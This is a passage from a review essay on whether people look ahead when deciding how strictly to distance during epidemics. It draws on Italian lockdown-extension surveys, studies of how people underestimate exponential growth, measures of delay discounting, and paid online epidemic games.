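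On 9 March 2020, the Italian government announced a national lockdown until 3 April, which it later extended to 13 April and then to 3 May. For *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures* (2023), Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues surveyed representative samples of 894, 891 and 912 Italians in March and April. They asked how long respondents expected the restrictions to last. They then described extensions of a few weeks, a few months or an indefinite period, in random order, and asked whether respondents would isolate more, less or as much as before.

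Most people said they would not change their behaviour. The share who said they would isolate less rose from 12.4% for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5% for an indefinite one, while the share who would isolate more stayed at about 17%.

People's answers also depended on how long they had expected the extension to be. When it was longer than expected, the ratio of people who would isolate less to people who would not change was about 1.5 times as high as when expectations were correct. The ratio was about twice as high when the extension was much longer than expected. Extensions shorter than expected had little effect.

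A planner could react to the bad news in this way. Suppose each day of full isolation lowers her payoff by 0.5, an infection lowers it by 50, and she expects to be safe when the restrictions end. If she has 20 days of isolation ahead, avoiding infection today is worth 50 − 10 = 40. If she learns that she must isolate for 60 days, it is worth only 50 − 30 = 20, because staying healthy now requires 40 more days of isolation than she had planned for.

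By the same reasoning, she should become more careful when the period turns out to be shorter, but people hardly did. Briscese and colleagues argue that people use their expectations as a reference point and react more strongly to disappointment than to good news. The pattern was similar among people who followed only some of the recommendations, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that many people were already isolating as much as they could.

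This is evidence, though not very strong, that people thought about the coming weeks or months. Researchers did not assign people their expectations, so those who expected a short lockdown may have differed in other ways. In the first survey, people who expected longer extensions were more afraid of falling ill, although controlling for this fear barely changed the results. The answers may also describe behaviour during the extension itself, when a myopic person tired of isolation would relax too.

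Phone data from about 170,000 Italians show that people stayed apart after the first lockdown extension but came closer together after the second. Briscese and colleagues suggest that disappointed expectations help to explain the change. Their own survey casts some doubt on this, because most respondents got what they expected. Between 8 and 10 April, 71% expected a further extension of a few weeks, and on 10 April the government announced one of about three weeks. Briscese and colleagues acknowledge that warmer weather, falling case numbers and frustration with repeated extensions are other possible reasons.

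### Beliefs about how infectious and deadly the virus is

Compliance also depends on how infectious people believe the virus to be, as Briscese and colleagues note, citing a 2022 study by Akesson and four co-authors. As the earlier example of better masks implies, a more infectious virus makes myopic agents more careful at the same prevalence, but it can make planners less careful because fewer of them can expect to escape infection. If people become less careful when they learn that the virus is more infectious, and their beliefs about its severity don't change, that suggests a fatalism effect.

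*Coronavirus Perceptions And Economic Anxiety* (2020) describes a survey from early in the pandemic that asked how many of 100 infected people would die and how many others one infected person would infect. On average, the answers were well above official and scientific estimates, though they varied widely. Overestimating the death rate makes both myopic agents and planners more careful. Overestimating infectiousness also makes myopic agents more careful, but it can make planners give up on being careful. Exaggerated beliefs therefore explain planners' early caution only if overestimating severity affected them more than overestimating infectiousness did.

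Psychologists also use "fatalism" for something different from the fatalism effect, which depends on thinking that infection is likely to come anyway, not that it will be fatal. *Fatalism in the context of COVID-19*, by Jimenez and colleagues, reports a survey of 590 people in mid-March 2020. Those who associated the virus with death were less inclined to take preventive measures. In the models, a deadlier illness has a higher infection cost, which gives both myopic agents and planners more reason to avoid it. People who associate the virus with death may also believe that nothing they do will help, but the survey shows only a correlation with intentions, which could reflect reverse causation or a third factor.

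### Underestimating exponential growth

A person may think carefully about the next two weeks and still predict wrongly how an epidemic will grow. Suppose prevalence is 0.1% and doubles every three days. After 15 days it will be 32 times as high, or 3.2%. Someone who expects it to rise by 0.1 percentage points every three days will predict only 0.6%. If she stays calm because she underestimates the danger, an observer may wrongly conclude that she does not care about the future.

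*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of this mistake among Americans, conducted in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. They misjudged the shape of the curve more than the scale of the outbreak.

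In the second study, the researchers warned a randomly chosen group that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly think growth is linear. This group made better guesses about the past week and was more supportive of social distancing than people who received no warning. A myopic person might have reacted the same way, because the warning could also have changed her estimate of how many people were infected that day.

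The third study avoids this problem. All participants read the current number of cases, learned that it was doubling every three days, and predicted the number 15 days later. One group first predicted the number on four dates in between, three days apart. Their final predictions were 173% higher on average than the other group's, and they were more supportive of distancing measures and a lockdown (p = 0.024). A statistical analysis linked the extra support to the higher predictions.

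Both groups had the same facts about the present, so a person who cared only about current danger would have had no reason to answer differently in the second group. The participants evidently cared about the coming two weeks. They had all the information they needed for a good forecast, but many worked it out only when the researchers took them through it step by step. A poor forecast therefore doesn't prove that a person has a short planning horizon.

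Supporting a lockdown is different from deciding to stay at home, though. A lockdown can slow an epidemic in a way that one person's caution cannot, so a selfish planner who sees that infections are about to rise sharply has good reason to want a lockdown. But she has less reason to avoid infection on her own if she now expects to catch the disease anyway. Underestimating growth can even make a selfish planner too careful, as in the models where people expect prevalence to stay constant.

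This may be one reason why the mistake does not seem to predict behaviour. *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior* (2020), a panel survey in seven US states, found no statistically significant link between people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth and staying at home, the number of days they went out, keeping six feet apart, an overall index of distancing or wearing a mask. The behaviour was self-reported, and other influences could have hidden a weak effect. Still, helping people to forecast better may change their opinions about policy more than their own social lives.

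### Measured patience

Psychologists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A person has steeper delay discounting if rewards lose value faster for them as the delay grows. If people stay at home because they care about the future, we might expect patient people to keep more distance.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who discount the future more steeply comply less with protective measures. Lloyd, McKay and colleagues (2021), in *Delay discounting and under-valuing of recent information predict poorer adherence*, found that steeper discounting was associated with less social distancing. According to *Delay discounting of money and health outcomes, and adherence to policy guidelines*, it was not associated with active violations of the lockdown, such as meeting in groups. The same article cites a study by Byrne and colleagues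 in which Americans who discounted more steeply were less likely to wear masks and keep their distance. It also cites a study by Wismans and colleagues in which students who discounted more steeply reported more compliance, although those with a more impulsive personality reported less.

Even a consistent correlation would be hard to interpret. In Lloyd and colleagues' study, people who discounted the future more steeply felt less able to keep their distance. Someone short of money may prefer cash today and have a job she cannot do from home, but still care about next month as much as anyone else.

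The models also do not clearly predict that patient people will be more careful. In the earlier example of an uncertain vaccine date, mild discounting weakened the fatalism effect and nearly doubled the planner's distancing. The students who discounted steeply and complied more could, in principle, have been behaving like selfish planners, but their answers alone do not show this.

### Epidemics played for money

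In an experimental game, researchers control the disease and know exactly what each choice costs. They can therefore calculate what a selfish player should do and compare it with what players do when their decisions affect their earnings.

In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, Chen, Griffith and colleagues (2013) ran two games of 53 players and 45 rounds. They recruited players through online advertisements and paid them in gift cards. A healthy player earned 0.6 points per round and an infected player 0.1. An infection lasted four rounds and left no immunity. Each round, healthy players could buy complete protection until the next round for 0.35 points in one game and 0.45 in the other. Without it, their risk of infection was 80% of the prevalence. Players knew this rule and saw the previous round's prevalence.

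Many players bought protection, which shows that they were thinking ahead to some extent. They had to pay for it at once, but an infection reduced earnings only from the next round, so a player with a discount factor of zero would never have bought it.

The payoffs can also be used to compare a myopic agent with a planner. An infected player loses 0.5 points in each of four rounds, or 2 points in total. At 40% prevalence, an unprotected player has a 32% risk of infection and an expected loss of 0.64 points. A myopic agent who treats infection as a fixed loss of 2 points would therefore buy protection at either price.

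A planner would take into account that she would have to buy it again in every later round. If she always does so at the lower price, she earns 0.25 points per round. If she never does, and x is her risk of infection in a healthy round, she earns on average

(0.6 + 0.4x)/(1 + 4x)

With an x of 0.32, this is about 0.32 points, so she is better off without protection. If prevalence stays constant, she should pay the lower price only when prevalence exceeds 73%, and she should never pay the higher one. Even if nobody protected themselves, prevalence would settle at about 69%. Apart from the last few rounds, selfish planners would therefore have had no reason to buy protection once the disease had reached a steady level.

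The actual players bought enough protection to keep prevalence well below the level it would reach without any. This fits the myopic agent better than the planner. But the myopic agent buys protection whenever prevalence is above 22% at the lower price or 28% at the higher one, while most players did not follow any threshold. In round 10, a rise of 10 percentage points in prevalence made a player 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to buy protection, and by the end of the game the effect was 22 to 23 points.

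Players' own experience of infection also affected their choices. If a player had caught the disease after half of her risky choices instead of a quarter, she was about 12.5 percentage points more likely to protect herself in later rounds. Chen and colleagues conclude that people were "backward-looking" and that this contradicts the usual models of forward-looking agents. It also contradicts models of myopic optimisers, who know the rules and need only the current prevalence to decide. Players may have learned from experience because they did not fully trust or understand the stated risk.

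Experience outside a game can have a similar effect. *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase* (2022) studies people's choices in a distancing game and reports that living through the outbreak there made people keep more distance for a long time. This change could reflect a greater fear of the disease, which would raise the infection cost in either model. The game cannot show whether people plan ahead over an epidemic, because each round has its own outbreak. Neither can the experiment in *Social distancing in networks* (2020), where players make one choice before the disease spreads.

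van Baal, Walasek and Hohwy (2022), in *Modelling pandemic behaviour using an economic multiplayer game*, made lockdowns the main danger. In January 2021, 134 people in the UK played 40 rounds in groups of up to 11, for up to £10. Each player received 100 points per round and could give up as many as 40 to isolate. Being infected cost nothing, and nobody knew who had the virus. But when six players in a group were infected, everyone lost either 60 or 90 points in each of the next two rounds.

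Simulations showed that a selfish player would earn most by never isolating, whatever the others did. Real players gave up about 22 points per round on average to isolate, more than half the maximum. When they expected others to isolate more, they isolated more too, instead of taking advantage of other people's caution. They also gave up more points when lockdowns carried a larger penalty (a median of 23.7, compared with 20), although this difference appeared only in the second half of the game. The players evidently cared about a future loss, but selfish planning does not explain why they gave up points to prevent it.

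Players also acted late, isolating most when a lockdown was almost unavoidable, although caution would have been more effective when only one person was infected. Each additional infected player made the others give up about 1.3 more points directly, and about as much again because they expected one another to be more careful. Van Baal and colleagues think that players underestimated exponential growth, but add that players may have begun by exploring what happened if they isolated little. Players could also have been reacting to current case numbers without forecasting.

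Players' stated intentions in the game were close to their actual choices, which offers some reassurance about surveys of intentions. Before each choice for real money, players said how much they would isolate if the others isolated to various degrees. The median answer for the level of isolation they expected from the others was 22.5 points, and the median actual choice was 22.1. Players gave these answers moments before choosing, within a single game, so the result does not show that people carry out plans for the coming months.

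Researchers could adapt such games to test foresight directly. *The economic and health impacts of contact tracing and quarantine programs* (2022) describes an experiment in which groups of 12 to 15 people choose their level of activity each round. They see how many players are infected and how active the group was in the previous round. If the organisers told some groups that a vaccine would arrive after round 10 and others after round 30, any difference in activity between them in the first round would have to come from what players expected.

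### Which results point to foresight

The most convincing evidence that people look ahead comes from a forecast of only 15 days, and the Italian answers concern weeks or months. None of the experiments shows that people plan over a whole epidemic. The table sorts the main results by what they suggest about foresight.

| Result | What the researchers measured | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who forecast growth in steps support distancing more (Lammers and colleagues) | Opinions | Attention to the future |
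| Italians would isolate less if restrictions lasted longer than expected (Briscese and colleagues) | Intentions | Attention to the future, but good surprises should matter too |
| Players buy protection against later losses (Chen and colleagues) | Paid choices | Attention to the next few rounds |
| Americans underestimate recent growth in cases (Lammers and colleagues) | Guesses | Poor forecasting |
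| Players isolate most when a lockdown is close (van Baal and colleagues) | Paid choices | Poor forecasting, or a reaction to current cases |
| Vaccine news makes people less willing to distance (Andersson and colleagues) | Intentions | Neither model, unless the news also reduced fear |
| Players who were infected more often protect themselves more (Chen and colleagues) | Paid choices | Neither model, if players understood the risk |
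| People who associate the virus with death intend to do less (Jimenez and colleagues) | Intentions | Neither model |
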